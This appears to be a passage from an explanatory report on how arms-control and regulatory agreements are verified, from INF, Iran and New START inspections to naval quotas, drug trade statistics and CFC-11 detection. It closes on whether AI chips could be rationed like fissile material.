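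The INF Treaty provided for only 13 years of inspections, so its gate monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*. The Americans stayed on at Votkinsk under START, a separate treaty on long-range missiles. The United States later accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, a finding that the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* examines. Russia denied it, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019. American officials dated the missile's first tests to about 2008, when American monitors were still at Votkinsk, but the monitors could not see it because it came from another manufacturer.

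### Caps and instruments in Iran

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. These were the main terms on enrichment:

| Subject | Limit or check | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | At most 3.67 per cent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, or the equivalent (about 203 kg of uranium) | 15 years |
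| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of Iran's oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | 1,044 centrifuges, but no uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| IAEA access to Natanz | Daily, if the agency asked | 15 years |
| Main centrifuge parts | Inventory and continuous monitoring of production | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring of production and imports | 25 years |

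The legal stock contained

203 × 0.0367 ≈ 7.4 kilograms

of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity. Even with perfect enrichment, Iran could not have made a bomb from that stock without adding more uranium. The American government estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal. The caps gave other governments more time to respond, while the instruments let them start sooner.

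One of these instruments, an online enrichment monitor, sits on a pipe that carries uranium gas from the centrifuges. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a detector beside the pipe can measure how much of it is there. Sensors for pressure and temperature give the total amount of gas, and

enrichment = uranium-235 in the pipe / all uranium in the pipe.

If Iran had switched from enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent to enriching it to 20 per cent, the gamma signal at the same pressure would have risen more than fivefold. Previously, inspectors had to take samples and send them to a laboratory abroad, which could take weeks. The nuclear deal also allowed electronic seals, which record when someone opens them and report their status to inspectors on the site.

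Monitoring centrifuge parts could even help against secret plants. If inspectors know how many rotors a country has made and can account for every one, whether installed, in storage or broken, then none are left over for a hidden plant. To supply one, a cheating government would also need a hidden workshop to make more rotors.

In 2018 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that inspectors spent 3,000 days a year in Iran and had placed about 2,000 seals there. The IAEA (2025) put the annual cost of monitoring the deal and applying Iran's Additional Protocol at €10.4 million. Much of the work depended on voluntary funding from governments, which provided €4.6 million of this outside the agency's regular budget.

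### How the record broke, 2021–2025

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within its main limits. Iran openly began to exceed those limits in July 2019, and inspectors confirmed the first breaches within days. The monitoring worked as intended but could not keep either government in the deal.

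In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended most of the extra monitoring. For a time the agency's cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and promised to release them only if it got relief from sanctions. Complete recordings could have preserved continuity of knowledge if Iran eventually handed them over. But an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj that June destroyed one camera, and Iran removed the others there. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, told the IAEA's board that confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge "had recently significantly further declined", in a statement quoted by Crisis Group. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and enrichment monitors that the agency had installed for the deal.

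If a workshop can make 50 centrifuge rotors a week and nobody monitors it for 40 weeks, it may have made anywhere from none to 2,000. Inspectors who return to Iran can count the centrifuges it shows them, but they can't tell from that how many others exist. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi reported that the agency had not had access to Iran's workshops since February 2021 and could give no information on how many centrifuges the country had.

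The agency did much better with uranium, because the ordinary safeguards agreement still let inspectors into the enrichment plants. Before June 2025 they carried out inspections in Iran almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. During an unannounced visit to Fordow in January 2023, they found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them. Samples contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, which Iran called an unintended fluctuation. The visit was enough to expose the changed connections, but an online monitor on the right pipe might also have shown when the enrichment rose and for how long.

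The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly 49 times the deal's limit. It included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that. At 60 per cent, it would contain about

0.60 × 440.9 ≈ 265 kilograms

of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors knew how much dangerous material Iran had, even though they no longer knew how many machines it had to enrich the material further.

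### What inspectors can still account for

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation with the agency. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but in November Iran declared that agreement terminated. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency again stopped its work in Iran.

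In early June 2026 inspectors visited the nuclear power station at Bushehr, whose three units count as three of Iran's 22 declared facilities. The IAEA reported that it had received no information about the status of the other 19 and had no access to them during that period. It could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. The agency had confirmed that the attacks of June 2025 left 13 of the 22 facilities unaffected, so damage doesn't fully explain the refusal of access.

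Satellites have filled only part of the gap. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial images showed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The vehicles might have belonged to repair crews, or they might have taken the uranium away, and inspectors would have needed to go inside to find out which.

Inspectors have also never seen Iran's newest enrichment plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where at Isfahan the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Under a reporting rule that Iran stopped applying in February 2021, it should have given the agency design information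 as soon as it decided to build the plant. Inspectors also have no record of centrifuge production since then, so they have little basis for estimating how many centrifuges the plant could contain.

After a further report on 13 November 2026, The Business Times wrote that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), from the Iranian news site Tabnak, points out that this is not evidence of diversion. But by then 17 months had passed since the attacks began, and the agency's traditional goal was to detect a loss of high enriched uranium within one month. Grossi had said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the stock remained near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, but an impression is weaker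 evidence than a measurement.

If inspectors return, they can measure whatever they find, but the bombing has made any shortfall harder to interpret. If they find 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, the remaining 41 might be under rubble, might have leaked from damaged containers, or might be in a secret plant. Inspectors would have treated such a gap as an emergency before the attacks, but now Iran would have an innocent explanation that might take years to check.

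Diplomats have made little progress in restoring access. According to Tabnak, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 under which Iran might dilute the uranium under IAEA supervision, but Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the UK government criticises Iran for giving inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the months before the agency's September report. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran allowed two further visits to Bushehr in the autumn. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

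### Reports and visits under New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could have up to 800 missile launchers and bombers, including those not deployed.

The 1991 START treaty's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* provided for both short inspections and continuous monitoring. American monitors left the Votkinsk missile factory when START expired in December 2009. Under its successor, New START, Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled long-range missile left its factory, which gave American satellites a chance to follow it.

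The two governments exchanged data twice a year on the numbers and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers, each of which had its own identification number. They notified each other of changes in between. Each side could also make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites such as storage depots.

At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose so that they could count the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. If a tenth of all missiles carried more warheads than the hosts had declared, ten random checks would have a

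1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

chance of finding at least one of them. If only 2 per cent of the missiles were wrong, the chance would fall to about 18 per cent. But with 500 missiles, one extra warhead on each of that 2 per cent would add only ten warheads, which is less than 1 per cent of the limit. The checks were weakest where cheating mattered least.

The United States and Russia each judged the other's compliance, without an international agency, using their own intelligence, the shared data and the visits. They raised complaints in a joint commission. By early 2023 they had made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Until then, the State Department's yearly reports had found Russia in compliance. Russia complained that it could not confirm that some American submarine launch tubes and bombers, which the United States had converted and no longer counted, were unable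 to carry nuclear weapons. Regular visits can evidently still leave disputes about what inspectors have seen.

The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, saying travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States. That November, Lewis and Stein (2022) asked in *New New START or New Finish?* how inspections could work during the war in Ukraine. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing inspections and a meeting of the commission, though not for exceeding the limits. In February President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the limits. The United States then withheld most of its own data.

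Without inspections, the United States could still count Russian silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but its warhead count was much less certain because satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. If Russia had put one more warhead on each of 200 missiles, it would have added almost 13 per cent of the 1,550-warhead limit with little visible change. The State Department later said it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2023, although it thought any excess was probably small.

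The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the limits for another year, but the United States did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. By October, Kommersant reported that there was no treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new agreement. The United States wants any new treaty to include China, while Russia wants British and French weapons considered, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

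Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Agreeing on that need does not restore the limits or the inspections.

### Staying and getting inside

| | INF gate monitoring | Iran deal | New START |
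|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors checked | Large loads leaving one plant on each side | Uranium, centrifuges and their parts | Declared missiles, bombers and warheads |
| How often | All the time | Instruments all the time, with visits as often as daily | Up to 18 visits a year by each side |
| Approximate effort | Up to 11,000 inspector-days a year on each side | 3,000 inspector-days a year | A few hundred inspector-days a year on each side |

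Inspectors were stationed permanently at Votkinsk but could not enter the factory, while New START inspectors entered missile bases but stayed only briefly. Inspectors who stay can record what moves in and out, and those who get inside can check what is there. If the host lets them return after a gap, they can check a stock again, but they cannot observe what a workshop made while nobody was watching.

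Permanent monitoring is most valuable for things that are easy to move and hard to count again. Centrifuge rotors are small enough to move in a van, so a few months without records can leave lasting doubt about how many there are. Missile silos are fixed in place, and a government can't easily build or remove one between visits without satellite images showing it, which helps explain why New START could work without resident inspectors.

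Instruments can provide much of this continuous monitoring, but someone still has to maintain them, collect the data and find out why a camera has stopped. At Karaj, the agency needed physical access to replace its cameras, and Iran withheld that access for months.

### Cost, espionage and consent

None of these arrangements ended because of cost, although cost could limit larger ones. Thirty people could monitor one missile plant, but a treaty that stationed 30 at each of 20 plants would need 600. Short visits are much cheaper, and sealed instruments can reduce the number of inspectors living on site.

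Espionage is harder to deal with. At Votkinsk, each side had a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, because its own inspectors were in the other's country. The two sides could also adjust CargoScan to meet Soviet concerns. Iran had no such leverage, because it had no inspectors in American plants. In November 2026, after the United States had offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the reward might encourage IAEA inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that the agency would try to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times. Iran had some reason for suspicion, because American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping in the 1990s.

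Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Attacks followed critical IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026, but that does not show that inspectors supplied the targets. Western governments knew about Natanz and Fordow before inspectors first went there. Still, an accurate report of where 440.9 kilograms of uranium is stored would be useful to an attacker. According to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA's board that his country would not accept being bombed while others demanded detailed information about its sites. Putin made a similar argument in 2023 after Ukrainian drones struck a Russian bomber base. Soviet diplomats feared in 1947 that inspectors would help produce a target list, and continuous monitoring makes such a list more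 current.

Every arrangement also depended on the host's consent. Without it, inspectors could not hold a train at Votkinsk, keep their cameras in Iran or enter a Russian missile base. A refusal gives a warning, because a government cannot expel inspectors secretly. But the warning is ambiguous when the government has another plausible reason, such as sanctions, an epidemic or a war. The State Department treated Russia's refusal as a violation but not as proof of extra warheads. That was reasonable, but American planners still had to decide how many extra warheads to assume.

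## Have quotas checked mainly by national reports held?

Some agreements send no inspectors, so they don't need a host country's consent. Each government accepts a national quota and reports its own figures, and the others check those figures against whatever they can learn from outside the country. Governments have limited warships, medicinal drugs and ozone-destroying chemicals this way. They kept some of these limits rather well, but some governments cheated for years before anyone could prove it.

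### Warships by the ton

The main naval powers met in Washington in November 1921 to stop a battleship-building race. The treaty they signed the next February allowed Britain and the United States to keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted a better ratio, but American codebreakers were reading its delegation's telegrams and knew it would settle for this one. Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts the capital ships given up at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* explains that the treaty listed by name the ships each navy could keep or finish, so a foreign naval attaché could compare the list with what he saw in harbour.

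The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no total for cruisers, and governments soon competed in those instead. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, traces the Anglo-American rivalry that followed. A second treaty, agreed in London in 1930, added cruiser quotas, which EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* lists:

| | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) |
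|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 |

Britain wanted many light cruisers to patrol its empire, while the United States preferred heavy ones to escort its battle fleet. Japan's limit was about 60 per cent of the American tonnage for heavy cruisers and 70 per cent for light ones. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also postponed replacement battleships until after 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy. This rule was easy to check because a single new British, American or Japanese battleship under construction would have broken it.

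A government that laid down a new ship told the others its main dimensions and its standard displacement, meaning the weight of the ship ready for sea but without fuel or spare boiler water. Nobody came to measure it. Historians have since worked out many of the real weights, given here in round figures:

| Ships | Country | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara-class cruisers | Italy | 10,000 | 11,500 |
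| Myōkō-class cruisers | Japan | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Mogami-class cruisers | Japan | 8,500 | 11,000 |
| Littorio-class battleships | Italy | 35,000 | 40,500 |
| Bismarck | Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 |

Germany was outside the Washington and London treaties, but a 1935 agreement limited its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's tonnage. Some of the excess was accidental. Japanese designers, for example, underestimated how much the Myōkō class would weigh, but their government did not correct the figure it had given.

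A photograph could show a ship's length and width but not its weight. A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton. Take a cruiser 600 feet long and 60 feet wide whose hull, because it tapers, fills about 70 per cent of that rectangle at the waterline. It sinks one foot deeper for every

600 × 60 × 0.7 / 35 = 720 tons

of extra weight. Another 1,500 tons of armour would therefore make it float about two feet deeper. But 2,000 tons of oil would make it float nearly three feet deeper, so someone watching from the quay could not tell armour from fuel.

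In 1936 the Zara-class cruiser Gorizia needed repairs and had to use the British dock at Gibraltar. The British examined the hull there and confirmed that the ship was well over the limit. They did worse with the Bismarck. The naval staff largely accepted the German figure of 35,000 tons, and some officers took the shallow draught Germany reported as a sign that the ship was meant for the Baltic.

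All these false figures concerned ships that everyone knew about. No navy hid an extra battleship while the quotas were in force. Building one took about four years and a very large shipyard, and the finished ship had to use harbours where foreigners could see it. If Japan had made all its heavy cruisers a tenth too heavy, it would have gained about 11,000 tons, roughly the weight of one more cruiser spread across them. That could matter in a fight between two ships, but it would not have overturned the ratio between the fleets. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history website, describes the cheating as extensive but calls it unfair to dismiss the treaties as ineffective.

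Japan gained more by preparing for the end of the limits. It counted the Mogami-class ships as light cruisers because they carried 6.1-inch guns, then gave them 8-inch guns from 1939. It also built submarine tenders, which the quotas did not cover, with hulls that shipyards could later convert into aircraft carriers.

In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the quotas lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain, the United States and France agreed on a new treaty that set limits for individual ships. Naval Gazing describes the treaty's "escalator clauses", which let members exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so. The three countries raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons in 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building. Japan was building two battleships of about 64,000 tons behind large screens. American intelligence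 knew Japan had new battleships but underestimated their size until late in the war.

### Two governments' records of one shipment

In the 1920s drug traffickers got much of their morphine, heroin and cocaine from licensed factories in Europe, which made far more than patients needed. Under a 1925 convention, governments sent trade statistics to a Permanent Central Board in Geneva. Under a 1931 convention, they also began to limit what the factories could make.

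Governments largely set their own quotas. Article 2 of the 1931 convention, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Series No. 863*, required each government to send the Board a yearly estimate for each drug in each of its territories. If a government missed the deadline, a separate Supervisory Body made the estimate as far as it could. Governments therefore had good reason to reply, or a committee abroad would decide how much morphine their hospitals needed. The Supervisory Body could question a government's estimate but could change it only with that government's consent. A country's factories could then make enough to meet its own estimate, fill export orders and keep a reserve.

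According to UNODC, the United Nations drugs office, some members of the League of Nations' opium committee thought the existing Board could have examined the estimates. The estimates were easy to revise. The League of Nations' *Progress Report by the Secretary* (1937) mentions three batches of changes to the figures for 1936, covering 22 countries and 7 territories. Governments needed this flexibility because an epidemic can suddenly increase the need for medicine, but it also let them raise their own quotas by asking, which the naval powers could not do.

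The stronger check came from comparing the trade figures of two countries. Suppose a factory in country A makes 1,000 kilograms of morphine in a year and secretly sells 100 kilograms to traffickers. The country's accounts have to satisfy

opening stock + production + imports = use + exports + closing stock,

so someone has to explain where the 100 kilograms went. If the factory adds them to its sales to country B, A will report exports of 350 kilograms while B reports imports of only 250. The Board can see this gap without visiting either country. If the factory adds them to domestic use, A may exceed its own estimate. It could understate its production instead, but then it would seem to have bought too much raw opium, and the country that sold the opium has records too.

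An importer may also want to understate its purchases, to stay within its estimate, and then the seller's figures contradict it. A forged import permit comes to light in a similar way, because the government named on it has no record of the shipment. Unlike a government that runs both of the nuclear plants in a transfer, a cheat here would need help from a second government. (Manufacturers' sales records could offer a similar check on AI chips.)

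A mismatch between one country's reported exports and another's reported imports is only a reason to ask questions, because drugs may leave in December and arrive in January, or be stolen on the way. The quarterly figures also arrived late. In a declaration kept in the United Nations treaty collection, the United States said it could not promise to send its figures within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so the Board might not see a false entry for early January until June.

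When the Board found that a country had received more than its estimate allowed, it notified the other governments, which then had to stop approving new exports to that country for the rest of the year, with a few exceptions. The ban did not need that country's co-operation. The International Narcotics Control Board has done the work of both older bodies since 1968.

These checks do not detect a secret laboratory that buys opium from an unlicensed farmer and sells heroin to a smuggler. Neither the exporting nor the importing government records the sale, so their figures can still agree. As governments tightened control of licensed factories in the early 1930s, traffickers turned first to countries that had not joined the system, such as Turkey, and then to clandestine factories. In the terms used for fissile material, this was a shift from diversion to undeclared production. The system had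 even less effect where officials condoned the trade, as Japanese authorities did in occupied China.

The limits on legal manufacture have worked far better than the attempt to limit total supply. Criminals now make thousands of tonnes of cocaine a year, while doctors use well under one tonne. A government can honestly report that its legal cocaine is within its estimate, but that figure is almost no guide to how much cocaine is in the country.

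### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Each country's quota started from its own past production and use, then fell in steps to zero for the most harmful chemicals. One of these was CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. Its use has been illegal in developed countries since 1996 and worldwide since 2010, according to the Australian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society's *Rogue CFC-11 emissions from eastern China*.

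Governments report their production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of each year. The treaty defines a country's consumption, apart from adjustments for chemicals it destroys or uses as raw materials, as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

No international inspectors visit the factories. From 2006 onwards governments reported almost no production of CFC-11.

Scientists had a way to check this. The American agency NOAA measures CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys the gas at a roughly known rate, about one part in 57 each year, so

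emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air.

In 2016 the air contained about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or roughly 5.3 million tonnes. Sunlight destroyed about 92,000 tonnes that year, but the total fell by only about 23,000. Factories, old foam and old equipment must therefore have released about 69,000 tonnes.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, did this calculation more carefully. The concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017. They estimated that emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000.

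A verifier with only this estimate, accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm as in the plutonium example, would detect a rise of 13,000 tonnes about five times in six, but a rise of 3,000 tonnes only about one time in seven. A smaller group of illegal factories could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

Montzka and colleagues also found that the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so this pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, high CFC-11 readings began to coincide each autumn with high readings of other industrial gases when the wind had come from eastern Asia. This had not happened before 2013.

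They still had to rule out innocent explanations. Changes in upper-atmosphere winds could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The gas might also have come from foam made before the ban, a problem like that of old uranium particles at former weapons sites. But old foam could explain the measurements only if the share of its CFC-11 that leaked each year had doubled in 15 years. Demolishing buildings might release more gas, but this should have begun in the richer countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. The team concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

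### Finding the factories

The global figures showed how much CFC-11 was escaping but gave only a rough idea of where. Stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, recorded sharp rises when polluted air reached them. Researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched the readings. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, their account in Dialogue Earth, puts the increase from eastern China at around 7,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. Their 2019 study attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to the region. They could not locate the rest because much of the world was out of the stations' range.

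The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that in 2018 the campaign group's investigators found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers. Reporters from The New York Times also traced the gas to small factories. These visits showed who was using the gas and why, which atmospheric measurements could not. However, the campaign group's evidence came from particular companies, so it could not establish how much the whole industry used.

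China inspected its factories in 2018 and 2019. According to a 2021 research release on idw, a German science news service, it told other governments that it had found only small amounts of banned chemicals, far less than the atmospheric measurements implied. It also reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production plants. The discrepancy was never resolved. Inspectors may have missed some factories or reached others after production had stopped.

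Later measurements showed the success of the crackdown much more clearly than the inspection reports did. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that global emissions fell by 26 per cent in a single year, from about 70,000 tonnes to about 52,000, which was close to the level before the increase. Park and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimated that eastern China released only about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, also back to its earlier level. The fall came before COVID-19 slowed the economy. The region accounted for about 60 per cent of the global decline, give or take 30 percentage points, so factories elsewhere had probably stopped as well.

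Nobody knows how much CFC-11 the factories made. Some escaped during production, but much remained in the foam and will leak out over decades. Montzka and colleagues calculated that unreported production was probably between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year in 2013–2018, and that it added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the gas held in foam. An inspector with access to the factories' records might have narrowed these ranges considerably.

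Scientists had feared that continued illegal production could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years. A UN-sponsored assessment later put the probable delay at one year, according to The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is back on track, scientists say* (2023). Montzka told the newspaper that the foam could add a few more years if it contained a large amount of the gas.

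### Where the measurements run out

In 2021 the atmospheric chemist Ray Weiss said that the treaty's members were taking steps to cover more of the world with measuring stations, according to the University of Bristol. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the members discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on terms for the countries that would host them. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that no decision followed. Governments also failed to agree on better licensing, data reporting and measures against illegal trade. Even a system without factory inspectors needs instruments on some country's territory, and that country may hesitate to host a station that could expose its own industry or a neighbour's.

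The meeting also considered HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making another refrigerant. Air measurements still show a different amount from what governments report. The members asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share observations voluntarily. Such measurements can evidently show that reports are wrong or incomplete long before anyone agrees on which country's report is at fault.

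Legal exemptions may turn out to do more harm than the illegal CFC-11. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, so a government can report their use and leakage accurately and remain within its quota. Its drafters allowed this because they expected only about 0.5 per cent to escape and production to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites a study in Nature Communications which found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. At current rates, these emissions could delay the recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions by about seven years.

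### Who cheats, how much and for how long

Private foam makers broke Chinese law as well as the treaty, so the government could shut them down without giving up any of its stated goals. Foreign measurements helped it enforce its own ban. The Italian and Japanese governments, by contrast, had ordered their overweight cruisers themselves. Italy did not want to scrap the Gorizia after the British examined it, and the naval treaty provided no inspectors or court to make it do so.

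Trade records help only when the goods cross a border and at least one side reports honestly. They would probably have missed most of the CFC-11 if, as the evidence suggests, Chinese companies made it and used it in foam within China. Only air measurements gave other governments evidence that did not depend on company or government records. The nearest equivalent for plutonium is measuring krypton-85, a radioactive gas that reprocessing plants release. But legal plants release it too, and a small secret plant's emissions may be hard to distinguish from theirs. Centrifuge plants release far less material that could be detected from a distance.

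Other governments could also tolerate a fair amount of cheating on ships and CFCs. The extra CFC-11 was less than 4 per cent of peak global emissions, which were roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. A cruiser 15 per cent over its limit still gave a navy only one ship. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a loss of 0.1 per cent, or 8 kilograms, is enough for a bomb.

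The illegal CFC-11 went unexplained for about five years, but governments still corrected the problem before it did much lasting damage. A navy that saw a rival start a battleship had about four years to build one of its own. A well-prepared government with plutonium metal could finish the parts of a bomb long before its next quarterly or annual report was due.

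## Can computing capacity be counted and rationed like fissile material?

Eight kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, but a single AI chip is harmless. Developers train the leading AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once, and that many chips need large buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A dangerous quantity of chips is therefore much bulkier than one of plutonium, which makes chips easier to ration. In several other respects they are harder to ration.

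| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Enrichment plants in more than a dozen countries | One company makes nearly all the most advanced processors |
| Physical signature | Radiation, and traces that reveal age and enrichment | Nothing distinctive in one chip; heat and power use in large groups |
| Ease of concealment | Enough for a bomb fits in a car | Thousands of chips need a data centre, or several small ones |
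| Ageing | Lasts for thousands of years | Wears out or falls behind within years |
| Civilian demand | Mostly for low enriched uranium, which needs more enrichment before it will work in a bomb | Mostly for the same chips that a violator would want |
| Effect of use | Reactors consume it and explosions destroy it | The chip is still there afterwards |

Material balance accounting is less useful for chips because using them doesn't reduce their number. If someone takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a plant, inspectors may notice that it is missing. A government that uses 10,000 declared chips for a forbidden training run still has all 10,000 afterward, in the same racks and with the same serial numbers. The run uses up only chip time. A government can't save unused chip time for later as it can plutonium, but it can keep the trained model. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework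 for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, warned that thieves could copy a model's weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

Civilian demand also makes AI chips harder to ration than highly enriched uranium. Few power reactors need highly enriched uranium, so a government that makes it has to explain why. A government that buys 50,000 of the best AI chips can say that banks, hospitals and software companies want to use them, and that may well be true. A strict quota on chips would disrupt far more ordinary business than a ban on highly enriched uranium does.

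Chips age much faster than fissile material, which helps inspectors a little. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms, so a hidden stock stays dangerous. Chips break down, and companies usually replace them after several years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. If inspectors monitored all new production, a secret stock of old chips would slowly become less useful. It would still pose some risk, because better algorithms can let old chips do jobs they once couldn't.

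### Who makes the chips?

The strongest argument for rationing chips is that so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to an approved data centre. If this tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

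But a publicly known factory can still be outside the system. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes AI chips for Huawei without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which export controls keep out of China. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Huawei may not meet that target, and a 910C is somewhat weaker than an H100. But even 200,000 chips a year far exceeds the quota of about 50,000 over three years that the AI Diffusion Rule set for most countries. An agreement that relied on Taiwanese records and left out China would miss all of Huawei's SMIC-made chips.

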